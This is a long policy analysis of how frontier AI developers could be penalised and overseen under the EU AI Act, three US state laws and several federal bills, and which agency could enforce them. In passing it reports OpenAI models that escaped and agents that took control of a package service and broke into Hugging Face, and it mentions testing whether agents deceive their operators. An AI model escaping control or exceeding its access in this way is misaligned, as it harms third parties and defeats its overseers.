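The AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Its heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training uses more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers of these models must evaluate and mitigate the risks, whereas the three states leave the substance of the duties entirely to the company's own framework.

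The European Commission enforces the rules for these models through its AI Office. The office has sole authority over these rules, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), so a developer does not face 27 national regulators on the same question.

Suppose Alder sells its model in Europe and a newspaper reports that Alder's testers found a way around the biology safeguards. The Commission could begin with informal talks, then send a formal request for the exam results and the testers' notes. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline. The Commission could fine Alder for a false or incomplete answer even if the model turned out to be safe.

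The Commission can evaluate the model itself if the documents do not settle the matter, or to investigate a systemic risk, especially after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It may appoint outside experts to do the testing. CMS, a law firm, noted that the proposed procedural rules would let officials demand access to the model through a programming interface, and to its source code, weights and hosting infrastructure. The Commission can also fine a developer for refusing access.

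The Commission can then require Alder to comply with its documentation duties. If the evaluation produced a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, the Commission can require Alder to reduce that risk. It can also restrict the model's sale, or require Alder to withdraw or recall it. If Alder offers commitments instead, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

The Commission can fine Alder only if it finds that Alder broke the rules intentionally or negligently. It must first send Alder its preliminary findings and hear Alder's reply. It then sets the fine according to the gravity and duration of the violation, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it. The Commission doesn't have to take every enforcement step. For example, if Alder's published documents proved a violation on their own, officials could open proceedings without testing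 the model.

Detailed rules on expert testing, time limits and access to the Commission's file entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

One gap in the Act is that its duties depend largely on placing a model on the market. A developer that kept its best model for internal research might therefore have no obligations in Europe for that model. The three states require summaries of risk from internal use, so their laws are stronger on this point.

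### The July 2026 amendments

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, mainly to delay its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), did not change the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, the article on fining their developers, or the dates when these provisions apply.

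PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* explains that EU enforcement began in August 2026 for newer models and will begin in August 2027 for models on the market before August 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days too late to get the extra year.

The amendments added powers over AI systems, the products that companies build on models. When one company makes both the model and the system, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the AI Office can now inspect its premises, seal its records and impose daily penalties until it obeys an order. Each daily penalty can be up to 5% of average daily income or worldwide turnover. A company with €36.5 billion in annual turnover averages €100 million a day, so it could owe up to €5 million a day.

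The model rules have no such daily penalty. Officials therefore have stronger tools for getting evidence about a chatbot than about the model inside it. The new powers may help indirectly, but only if the Commission has grounds to investigate the product under the rules for systems, and those rules mostly concern other harms.

### The enforcement record so far

None of the four laws has an established enforcement record. New York's and Illinois's laws are not yet in force, California's is eleven months old, and the European Commission has been able to fine model developers for only four months.

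The most specific accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had treated the model as "High" in cybersecurity, and the group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, which OpenAI had not put in place. OpenAI denied any violation, saying the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods.

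Because OpenAI wrote the rule in dispute, the attorney general would have to prove what the company meant by its sentence. It is unclear whether California has acted on the complaint. State attorneys general seldom discuss open investigations, so the lack of a public statement is weak evidence either way.

It is just as hard to know from outside whether the Commission has sent formal requests to developers since August. A fine this soon would be surprising. The Commission fined the social network X €120 million in December 2025 under a different law, the Digital Services Act, almost two years after opening proceedings. At that pace, a case opened in August 2026 would end in the summer of 2028.

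Congress can already copy these laws' definitions and see how companies write their frameworks, but the record is too short to show how courts will count violations, how near the maximum a typical penalty will be, or whether a $1 million fine changes anything a developer does. Good behavior by developers in 2026 would not show that the fine had changed what they do, because most of them had published frameworks before any law required it.

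### The executive order against state AI laws

The Trump administration would prefer that states had not passed AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. President Trump then tried a different approach, issuing an executive order on 11 December 2025. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* describes the order as authorizing federal lawsuits against states over AI laws that the administration sees as hindering innovation.

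The order directed the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws. It also directed the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state AI laws and to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them. The Justice Department set up the task force in January 2026, and in April it joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. That law concerns AI used in decisions such as hiring and lending, so the case did not test frontier safety duties.

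An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The task force has to persuade a judge, and its arguments against the frontier laws look uneven:

- It could argue that the laws burden interstate commerce. But in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the affected farms were in other states.
- It could argue that federal rules displace the state ones. With no federal frontier safety statute in force, there is little to displace them.
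- It could argue that forcing a company to publish its views on risk violates freedom of speech. This is probably the best of the three, since a federal appeals court in 2024 blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report on how they moderate content. A safety framework contains more plain fact than those reports did, but it contains opinions too.

States continued to enact AI laws after the order. New York Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act within days, and Illinois followed seven months later with a law stricter than California's. New York weakened its bill during the same weeks, but the changes brought it closer to California's law, and Hochul may have wanted that regardless of the order.

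California's law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency, so the Pentagon could in principle override part of it by contract. All three states let developers satisfy the incident-reporting rules by following an equivalent federal standard, if the state has approved one.

An act of Congress threatens these laws more than the task force does, and several of the federal bills would partly displace them. The administration would have to win in court more than once. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because developers offer the same models everywhere. If a judge struck down SB 53 on grounds specific to California, a developer doing business in New York and Illinois would still have almost all the same duties there.

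## The federal bills and the penalties they propose

By mid-September 2026, members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). Only a few would penalize frontier developers over catastrophic risk, and those few differ a good deal in what conduct they would penalize.

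### Testing by the Energy Department

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act on 29 September 2025. It would create a testing program at the Energy Department for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over material such as code, training data and model weights on request. Nobody could release a covered model commercially without meeting these requirements.

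A developer that broke either rule would owe at least $1 million a day. Nearly every other penalty in this field is a maximum. Because this one is a minimum, a judge could not reduce it to a token sum for a violation they thought trivial. The minimum would also be the same for every company, so a start-up and OpenAI would each owe at least $10 million for answering a request for documents ten days late.

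The bill would require developers to have their models tested before release, but not to pass the tests. Alder, the hypothetical developer whose model scored 63% on the biology exam, could take all of the Energy Department's tests, do badly on every one and still launch on schedule. The department would use what it learned to draft a plan for permanent regulation, and the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

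The bill has no preemption clause, so states could keep and enforce their own AI laws. Developers would have a federal duty in addition to any state ones, which gives them little reason to support the bill.

### The June draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, took a different approach in the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It is a discussion draft, which sponsors circulate for comment before introducing a bill. The draft, dated 2 June, covered cybersecurity, the workforce, education and research as well as frontier safety.

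The draft would have turned the strongest state safety rules into national ones. According to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, large developers would have had to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risk, report incidents to federal and state regulators, and submit to outside audits. Companies that failed to do so would have faced civil penalties and injunctions. The draft would also have protected whistleblowers from retaliation and let the Secretary of Commerce set minimum quality standards.

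In return, the draft would have barred states from regulating AI model development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Washington Examiner reported that the ban would have extended beyond catastrophic risk, displacing a California law that requires companies to publish summaries of their training data. It also reported that industry, civil society and labor groups all opposed the draft.

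A much narrower House bill followed on 25 June. It would require frontier developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).

### From the draft to the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act (Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act) seven weeks after the draft. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored it, and the House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

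The sponsors kept the frontier safety rules and dropped most of the rest. They also changed the safety rules in several ways:

- The ban on state laws became narrower but lost its three-year limit.
- Only very large developers would need a licensed verifier. The June draft would have required one of every large developer.
- A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run the system, where the draft had relied on CAISI, the department's existing testing center.
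- The Secretary of Commerce gained the power to suspend a model in an emergency.
- The whistleblower protections disappeared.

The last change is hard to defend, because a regulator that depends on developers' own reports needs insiders who can say when those reports are wrong. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points out that under the bill an employee could report an incident confidentially, as any member of the public could, but the bill would not stop the company from firing that employee afterwards. ARI made a similar complaint.

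Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was more positive, calling the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he said it still had flaws he wanted fixed. The sponsors included that comment in their press release, which Capitol Releases carried. OpenAI endorsed the bill's requirement for outside reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

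### Three tiers of developer

The U.S. House of Representatives text of 22 July adds duties as a developer grows. A company moves up a tier only if it passes both the revenue and the spending threshold. Both totals cover the previous 36 months and include affiliates.

| Tier | Threshold | Duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new or substantially modified model; make no knowingly false statement in it; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
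| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; send regular summaries of risk from internal use; register with the Under Secretary |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Retain a licensed verifier; give it access; answer its reports; publish them with redactions |

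If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, any frontier developer must also tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

A very large developer needs both the annual auditor and the licensed verifier. The auditor must have relevant expertise but needs no license. The verifier must report at least every six months, and the Under Secretary can demand an extra assessment at any time, for example after an incident.

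To register, a large developer must name its owners and contacts and pay a fee. A privately held company must list everyone with a stake of 5% or more, while a publicly traded one must list only holders of at least 50%, which most don't have. The fees may cover only the cost of the register, not the Under Secretary's technical staff.

A very large developer would have a year to hire a verifier, starting on the day the Under Secretary first licenses one able to take on a client. If the president signed the bill on 1 February 2027 and the first such license came on 1 December 2027, developers would have until 1 December 2028 to hire one, and the first report might not arrive until June 2029.

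The most demanding part of the bill might also never take effect, because the year would never begin if the Under Secretary licensed no private verifiers. The Secretary of Commerce appoints the Under Secretary, so an administration that disliked the law could block it by delaying the licenses. Someone might sue to force a decision, but such cases take a long time. A fixed backstop date, with CAISI doing the assessments until private verifiers were ready, would remove the problem.

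The bill protects verifiers from most lawsuits over a catastrophe. Nobody can sue the verifier that assessed the model, except over a death or serious injury caused by its willful misconduct, which the plaintiff must prove by clear and convincing evidence. A company that lost $2 billion in property would have no claim against a verifier that had lied. The bill does forbid verifiers to make knowing misrepresentations, but its civil penalties apply only to developers, so a dishonest verifier could lose its license, face an injunction or be prosecuted under general law. Some protection makes sense, because few firms would take on this work if one mistake could bankrupt them, but that reason doesn't justify protecting verifiers that deliberately lie about property risks.

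### What a violation would cost

The July text has three levels of civil penalty. Breaking the duties in the tier table costs up to $1 million per violation, and each day a violation continues counts as a new violation. Failing to register costs $10,000 a day. Defying an emergency order costs up to $10 million per violation, also counted daily, and a person who willfully defies one can go to prison.

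The daily count settles whether a continuing violation is penalized once or for each day it lasts, which the state laws leave open. A large developer that published its framework 200 days late could owe up to $200 million, rather than the $1 million that New York would probably allow. Penalties for separate violations also add up, so a developer that launched without its required report and failed to report an incident could owe up to $2 million a day.

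Some violations are harder to count. If Alder knowingly published a false exam score and left it online for 90 days, the government could argue that the violation lasted 90 days and ask for $90 million. Alder would answer that the bill forbids it to "make" a false statement, and that it did so once, on 1 June, so it owes at most $1 million. The bill's wording slightly favors Alder. Congress could settle the question by adding a duty to correct a false report, because a violation of that duty would plainly continue until the developer made the correction.

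Two penalties could apply to a failure to register. The first is a fixed $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million for a year. The second is up to $1 million a day for any violation of section 4 of the bill, which includes the registration duty. The government could ask for the larger penalty, but courts usually apply a specific penalty over a general one, so it would probably get only the smaller one.

Many penalty laws require judges to weigh factors such as the seriousness of the violation or the company's history. The July text lists no such factors and sets no minimum except for the registration penalty. One judge could impose $1,000 and another $1 million a day for the same missed deadline.

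The U.S. attorney general could bring these cases, as could any state attorney general who had signed up to receive the relevant federal reports, but only the U.S. attorney general could enforce an emergency order. A state would normally have to give notice before suing, and if the federal government then sued over the same violation, the state's case would pause until the federal one ended. The bill does not specify which government would keep the money from a case that a state won.

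Here is how the three texts compare:

| Proposal and date of text | Developers covered | What triggers a penalty | Amount | Who enforces it | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, September 2025 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Avoiding federal tests, or releasing a model without taking part | At least $1 million a day | Energy Department, with the Justice Department in court | No preemption clause |
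| Great American AI Act, draft of 2 June 2026 | Mainly large frontier developers | Breaking the framework, reporting or audit duties | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Commerce Department writes standards; courts impose penalties and injunctions | Three-year ban on state rules for developing models |
| FRONTIER Act, text of 22 July 2026: general duties | All three tiers, each for its own duties | Breaking a reporting, framework, audit or verification duty | Up to $1 million per violation per day | U.S. attorney general; state attorneys general who sign up | Permanent ban on "new substantive obligations" in three areas |
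| FRONTIER Act: registration | Large and very large | Operating without a current statement, filing a false one, or not paying the fee | $10,000 a day | Same | Same |
| FRONTIER Act: emergency orders | Any frontier developer, its affiliates and anyone knowingly helping them | Violating the order | Up to $10 million per violation per day | U.S. attorney general | Same |

The House bill would punish a company that keeps breaking a rule far more harshly than any state law does. Even a laboratory too small for the states' main penalties could owe $1 million a day for hiding a serious incident.

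The proposed fines are large, but the House bill and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would impose them mainly for procedural violations rather than for how dangerous a model is.

### The shutdown bill and the Senate talks

The July bill on emergency shutdowns, introduced in the House the same day the FRONTIER Act was referred to committee, would give the Department of Homeland Security the power to restrict risky AI systems. The FRONTIER Act would give a similar power to the Secretary of Commerce and make it the only means by which any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. No other law could authorize such a step unless it expressly referred to that section. If Congress passed both bills as drafted, a developer under a Homeland Security order could use that rule to argue that the order was void. Congress needs to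 pick one department, or at least write the two bills so that they refer to each other.

In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar have focused their talks on the duty of care that Reuters described in September. Under it, the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they had taken reasonable steps.

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, has also proposed a duty of care for AI developers. Her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* describes it as a duty to prevent and mitigate foreseeable harm to users. A duty owed only to users would not have covered Hugging Face, which was not using OpenAI's models when they broke in. To cover catastrophic risk, where most victims would be non-users, the Senate version would have to protect the public as well.

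A duty of care could apply to a developer that left a known danger in place, but it is hard to combine with a daily penalty. Unlike a missed deadline, carelessness has no obvious start date, so a court has to decide on which day a reasonable developer would have acted.

The OpenAI case shows how hard it can be to decide when carelessness began. If it began with the alert of 27 June and ended when OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, it lasted 22 days. If it began on 5 July, when responders found that agents had taken control of the package service, it lasted 14. At $1 million a day, the choice of start date would change the penalty by $8 million, and OpenAI would also argue that it had not been careless at all. Negotiators could avoid the dispute over dates by setting one penalty for the failure itself and a daily penalty only for ignoring a later order to fix it.

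Cruz has long preferred fewer rules. In September 2025 he introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would let AI companies apply for temporary waivers from federal regulations. A duty of care is therefore a large concession for him, and an end to state regulation is what would most likely make it worthwhile.

### Why preemption is the main bargaining point

Developers can already get voluntary accords from the White House, but only Congress or a court can give them relief from state law. Supporters of mandatory standards can therefore offer developers and skeptical Republicans a single national rulebook in exchange for real duties and penalties. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat who sponsored the act, praised it for replacing a patchwork of fifty state rules with uniform standards.

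Trading state laws for a federal one is risky for people who want strict rules. The state laws already exist and have penalties, while a federal law might be weak or an administration might not enforce it. Once Congress displaces the state laws, their supporters also lose their best means of getting developers to negotiate.

Under section 9 of the July text, no state may "adopt or enforce" a law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

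1. disclosing how they handle catastrophic risk;
2. outside audits and verification of that work;
3. reporting safety incidents to a government.

The sponsors clearly mean to target California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which the Office of Rep. Trahan names. But the bill's text names none of them, and the word "new" lets the states argue that their laws are not covered. California could argue that SB 53 is not new because it took effect more than a year before any federal law, or that a state rule identical to a federal one adds no new obligation. Developers would reply that "enforce" must refer to existing laws. They have the better argument, and I think most judges would agree, but the sponsors could prevent the lawsuit by deleting "new".

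The timing of preemption is a more serious flaw. Section 9 has no effective date, so it would apply as soon as the president signed the bill, but large developers would have a year to publish their first federal framework and hire their first auditor. If the president signed it on 1 February 2027, California would lose the power to enforce its framework rules that day, and the federal ones would begin on 1 February 2028. For those twelve months, Alder could ignore its own framework without breaking either law. Delaying preemption in each area until the matching federal duty begins would close the gap.

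Section 9 also leaves more to the states than its critics sometimes suggest:

- **Lawsuits.** States can still apply general laws that do not target AI developers, so ordinary negligence claims would survive.
- **Whistleblowers.** The three areas cover disclosures by a developer, not by its employees. California's protections for safety staff would therefore probably stay in force, which matters because the federal bill has none.
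- **Training data.** The July text reaches disclosures about training only where they relate to catastrophic risk, so the California law that the June draft would have displaced looks safe.
- **Direct limits on dangerous models.** A state law forbidding the release of a model without adequate safeguards is not a rule about disclosure, audits or incident reports.

The last of these could have the odd effect of displacing the mild state laws that now exist while leaving states room to pass a stricter one. Developers would surely argue that the stricter law conflicted with the federal system as a whole, and a court might agree, but the text of section 9 would not settle the question in their favor.

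The three states would mainly give up the ability to go further on their own. New York's new office could no longer add reporting requirements, and Illinois's annual audits, due to start in 2028, might never begin. States would also lose their broader rules against false statements about catastrophic risk. In exchange, their attorneys general could seek daily federal penalties much larger than the states' own. This would be a good trade if the federal rules worked, but the July text makes it permanent before anyone can know whether they do. The three-year limit in the June draft was better because Congress would have had to look at the results before renewing the ban.

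### The missing severability clause

The July text has no severability clause, which would state that the rest of the law should remain in force if judges strike down one part. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* calls it "a bold bet" to displace named state laws when the federal version might not survive in court.

The missing severability clause would not by itself invalidate the whole act, because courts normally remove the invalid part of a law and keep what can work alone. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), the Supreme Court struck down an exception to the federal ban on robocalls and left the ban in place.

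A developer might persuade a court that the framework and launch report duties violate freedom of speech. If the court struck down those duties but kept section 9, which preempts state laws, developers would have no federal disclosure rules and the states could not enforce theirs. If the court decided that Congress would not have wanted preemption without the duties, it would strike down section 9 too, and the states could enforce their laws again. The bill gives no guidance on this, so either result is possible.

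An ordinary severability clause could make things worse, since it would encourage the court to keep section 9. The bill needs a more specific clause that ends preemption in any area where a court blocks the federal duties. The clause should cover temporary injunctions as well as final judgments, because a case can take years and otherwise neither federal nor state rules would apply in the meantime.

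### Trahan's November revision

On 19 November Trahan's office released a summary of "her updated" FRONTIER Act and promised the full text later, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues ranked this revised version on 4 December alongside the MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act.

A summary is a poor basis for judging penalties because a court would apply the text, and the July summary and text differed slightly on minimum requirements. Until the revised text is available, the amounts and duties in the 22 July version are the most reliable guide to what the FRONTIER Act would do. The first things to check in the revised text are whether it includes a duty to carry out a verifier's fixes and when preemption begins.

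The July bill had three Republican sponsors, including Obernolte, while the November summary came from Trahan's office alone. A version without Republican sponsors might still pass the House next year, but it would be harder to get through the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes, and past a president who can veto it.

### The position in December

On 16 September, Trahan and Representative Don Beyer of Virginia led a bipartisan appeal for quick action (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). By 1 December, Trahan was looking to the next Congress, arguing in an op-ed that Targeted News Service summarized that voters had backed AI guardrails in the midterms and that Democrats could not wait until 2028 to deliver them.

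The current Congress ends on 3 January, so a frontier AI bill would almost certainly have to pass as part of a larger bill. The defense bill is the usual candidate because Congress passes it every year, often in December. Republican leaders tried to add preemption of state AI laws to it in late 2025 but gave up after opposition from both parties. Penalties for developers would face the same obstacle, because a deal on them depends on a deal on preemption.

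Democrats will take over the Senate Commerce Committee from Cruz in January. Maria Cantwell, its senior Democrat, is in line to lead it and proposed her own framework in October. Once Democrats control the committees, they will have less reason to accept broad preemption in order to get a hearing. They will probably still have to offer some preemption, because they will need Republican votes and the president's signature. New York's and Illinois's laws will be in force by then, which gives developers another reason to want a federal law and means the states would have more to lose if that law were weak.

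## Which federal agency could enforce the standards

The federal bills would assign enforcement of safety standards to different departments: Commerce under the FRONTIER Act, Energy under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, and Homeland Security under the July shutdown bill. None of these departments could do the whole job today. Neither could the White House's Super Intelligence Force, which has no statutory authority, as Stan noted in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026).

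To catch Alder, the hypothetical developer with the biology exam, an enforcer would need:

- technical staff who could see that 12 test subjects were too few, or rerun the exam themselves;
- secure facilities, because some weapons tests involve classified information and thieves want model weights;
- the power to demand documents and inspect systems, because most of the evidence is in Alder's own files;
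- enough money to hire those people and keep them;
- authority to write rules and issue orders;
- enough distance from both the AI industry and the White House to act against a company with friends in either.

Regulatory capture occurs when an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. It can happen without bribery if officials depend on companies for information, hope to work for them later, or hear from them far more often than from anyone else.

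| Agency | Approximate budget and staff | What it can already do | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (Commerce) | $10 million; enough for a few dozen people | Test models that developers agree to share | Legal powers, money |
| Bureau of Industry and Security (Commerce) | $191 million; several hundred people | Require an export license by letter | Authority over purely domestic risks |
| Energy Department | $50 billion; tens of thousands of laboratory staff | Test models by agreement, in classified facilities | Power over AI developers |
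| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (Homeland Security) | $2.9 billion; over 2,000 people | Issue warnings and help victims of attacks | Power over AI developers |
| Federal Trade Commission | $425 million; about 1,200 people | Demand documents, sue over deception | Weapons expertise, classified laboratories |

CAISI's budget is for fiscal year 2026 and the others are for 2025. Outside CAISI, most of the money goes to work unrelated to frontier AI.

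### CAISI

CAISI is the obvious candidate because it already evaluates frontier models. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that mainly develops measurements and voluntary standards. By late October the administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Its staff include Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that many people rate its technical talent among the strongest in Washington, but that no company or agency is legally required to listen to it.

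CAISI also has very little money. Congress appropriated $1.85 billion for NIST last year and allocated $10 million of it to CAISI, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, estimates that one technical employee costs about $350,000 a year in total. At that rate, $10 million would pay for 28 technical employees, with almost nothing left for computers. A loan raised CAISI's total to about $15 million in fiscal year 2026, but that year ended in September. CAISI's British counterpart has about eight times the $10 million allocation, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

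IFP estimates that CAISI would need $84 million a year to do the work that the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan assigns it. The president's budget for fiscal year 2027 requested $27 million. Representative Obernolte has suggested close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. IFP's estimate covers testing, research and standards, but not inspecting companies or building legal cases, so an enforcer would probably cost more. A developer at the FRONTIER Act's "very large" threshold spends $100 million on AI in 11 days.

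CAISI stretches its budget by working with companies. In October, Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with CAISI to measure how much a model could help a novice with dangerous work. The best of about 30 models answered roughly 67% correctly. Models mostly answered even the questions they identified as having a possible harmful use. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers can't train on them, which makes the results more trustworthy. But Meta, a frontier developer, agreed to buy 49% of Scale in June 2025. A regulator that used Scale's tests to penalize Meta's competitors would face complaints about a conflict of interest.

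CAISI is even less independent of the White House. According to Transformer, the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, in April after four days, partly because he had worked at Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026). Transformer also says that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to the White House about reports of that decision (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026).

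In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office. Supporters think closer ties to the White House could bring CAISI more influence and money. That is plausible for an advisory body, but an enforcer must be able to publish findings that embarrass a company the president favors.

### The Bureau of Industry and Security

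The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls, which the Commerce Department used in June 2026 to restrict Anthropic's Mythos-class models. On 12 June, Commerce sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented.

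The letter covered only foreigners, but Anthropic took both models offline for everyone. Two weeks later, Commerce restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes this as part of an "ad hoc regulatory regime". Commerce lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, as Miller reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). No other federal agency had restricted a frontier model so quickly or so broadly.

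The legal basis was probably the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Just Security explains that Commerce can privately notify a company that it needs a license for any activity that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has sent such notices fairly regularly to companies selling chips to China. Whether the power covers AI services is less clear. Harvard Law Review points out that the law has not settled whether a company "exports" anything when its model answers a foreigner's prompt. A developer would also struggle to get a court to decide the question, because Congress exempted most export-control decisions from ordinary judicial review.

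The government acted quickly at the expense of evidence and procedure. Anthropic said the letter didn't specify the government's concerns, according to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). S&P Global (2026) reported that BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the decision had no interagency review and didn't need one. CAISI appears to have tested the model a few days earlier, but Transformer found that CAISI's evaluations had little influence and that the outcome depended on a struggle among presidential advisers and business leaders.

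Export law also leaves out purely domestic dangers. It might not have covered OpenAI's escaped models, because OpenAI hadn't sold or sent them to anyone. BIS has useful investigators and legal tools, but a safety standard would need a separate statute with published criteria.

### The Energy Department and the Atomic Energy Commission

The Energy Department has the best facilities for testing whether a model could help somebody build a weapon. Its 17 national laboratories, which include the ones that design American nuclear weapons, have supercomputers and classified workspaces. Testers need to know the real secrets to tell whether a model has worked one out. In Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), an aide to Senator Cantwell's committee, discussing her October framework, said that biological and nuclear tests might need national security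 experts, while private testers could examine whether agents deceive their operators.

But the department is also a partner of the companies it would regulate. Its Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, uses AI to speed up scientific research. Two dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed agreements to take part. An official who held back a dangerous model could delay the department's own project.

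The department's own history includes a failure of this kind. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies and made the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both promoting the new industry and protecting the public from it. The division that developed reactors controlled much of the safety research budget and had its own preferred projects.

One result was that the public didn't see bad news. In 1957 government scientists estimated that a severe reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. When they updated the study in 1964 and 1965 for much larger reactors, the estimate rose as high as 45,000. The commission considered the assumptions unrealistic and didn't publish the update until 1973. At hearings on emergency cooling systems in 1972, the commission's own experts testified that they doubted its safety criteria.

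Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over regulation, and a separate agency took over development. That agency later became part of the Energy Department.

An agency's own mission can bias it as a regulator, even without much pressure from industry, which is a reason to be wary of Commerce as well as Energy. Commerce's stated purpose is economic growth, and it runs a program to help American AI companies sell abroad. The halt to CAISI's reports also resembles the case of the unpublished reactor study, although the administration's motive for the halt is less clear.

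Splitting the agency only partly solved the problem. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission found that the old promotional attitude still influenced the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had inherited many of the old agency's staff. Later critics complained that the commission was too restrictive. A regulator with no other purpose than safety has a reason to be, since it gets blamed for accidents but rarely for useful things that companies never build. In 2024 Congress ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to rewrite its mission statement so that it would not unnecessarily limit nuclear energy.

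The comparison with AI has limits. The government had invented nuclear reactors and employed many of the leading experts, so in 1974 Congress could divide a large, skilled staff in two. Commerce has no such staff. Reactors also take years to build, which gives a regulator time to review them, while a developer can copy a finished model in minutes.

### Homeland Security and the Federal Trade Commission

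The main candidate within the Department of Homeland Security is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It understands how attackers get into power grids and hospitals, and it could have helped warn Hugging Face in July. But CISA mostly advises and assists, and about a third of its staff left in 2025. IFP notes that CISA still had no access to Anthropic's Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities, weeks after its release.

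The Department of Homeland Security, which includes the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), inspected chemical plants that terrorists might attack until Congress let the program expire in July 2023. Any AI enforcer with a temporary mandate could lose its authority the same way. CISA seems better suited to receiving incident reports and warning victims than to judging whether a developer's safeguards are adequate.

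The Federal Trade Commission has much more experience enforcing orders against technology companies. It can demand reports from companies it doesn't suspect of wrongdoing, and in September 2025 it used that power to question seven companies about companion chatbots. But it has few people who could evaluate a frontier model, and it has no weapons laboratories.

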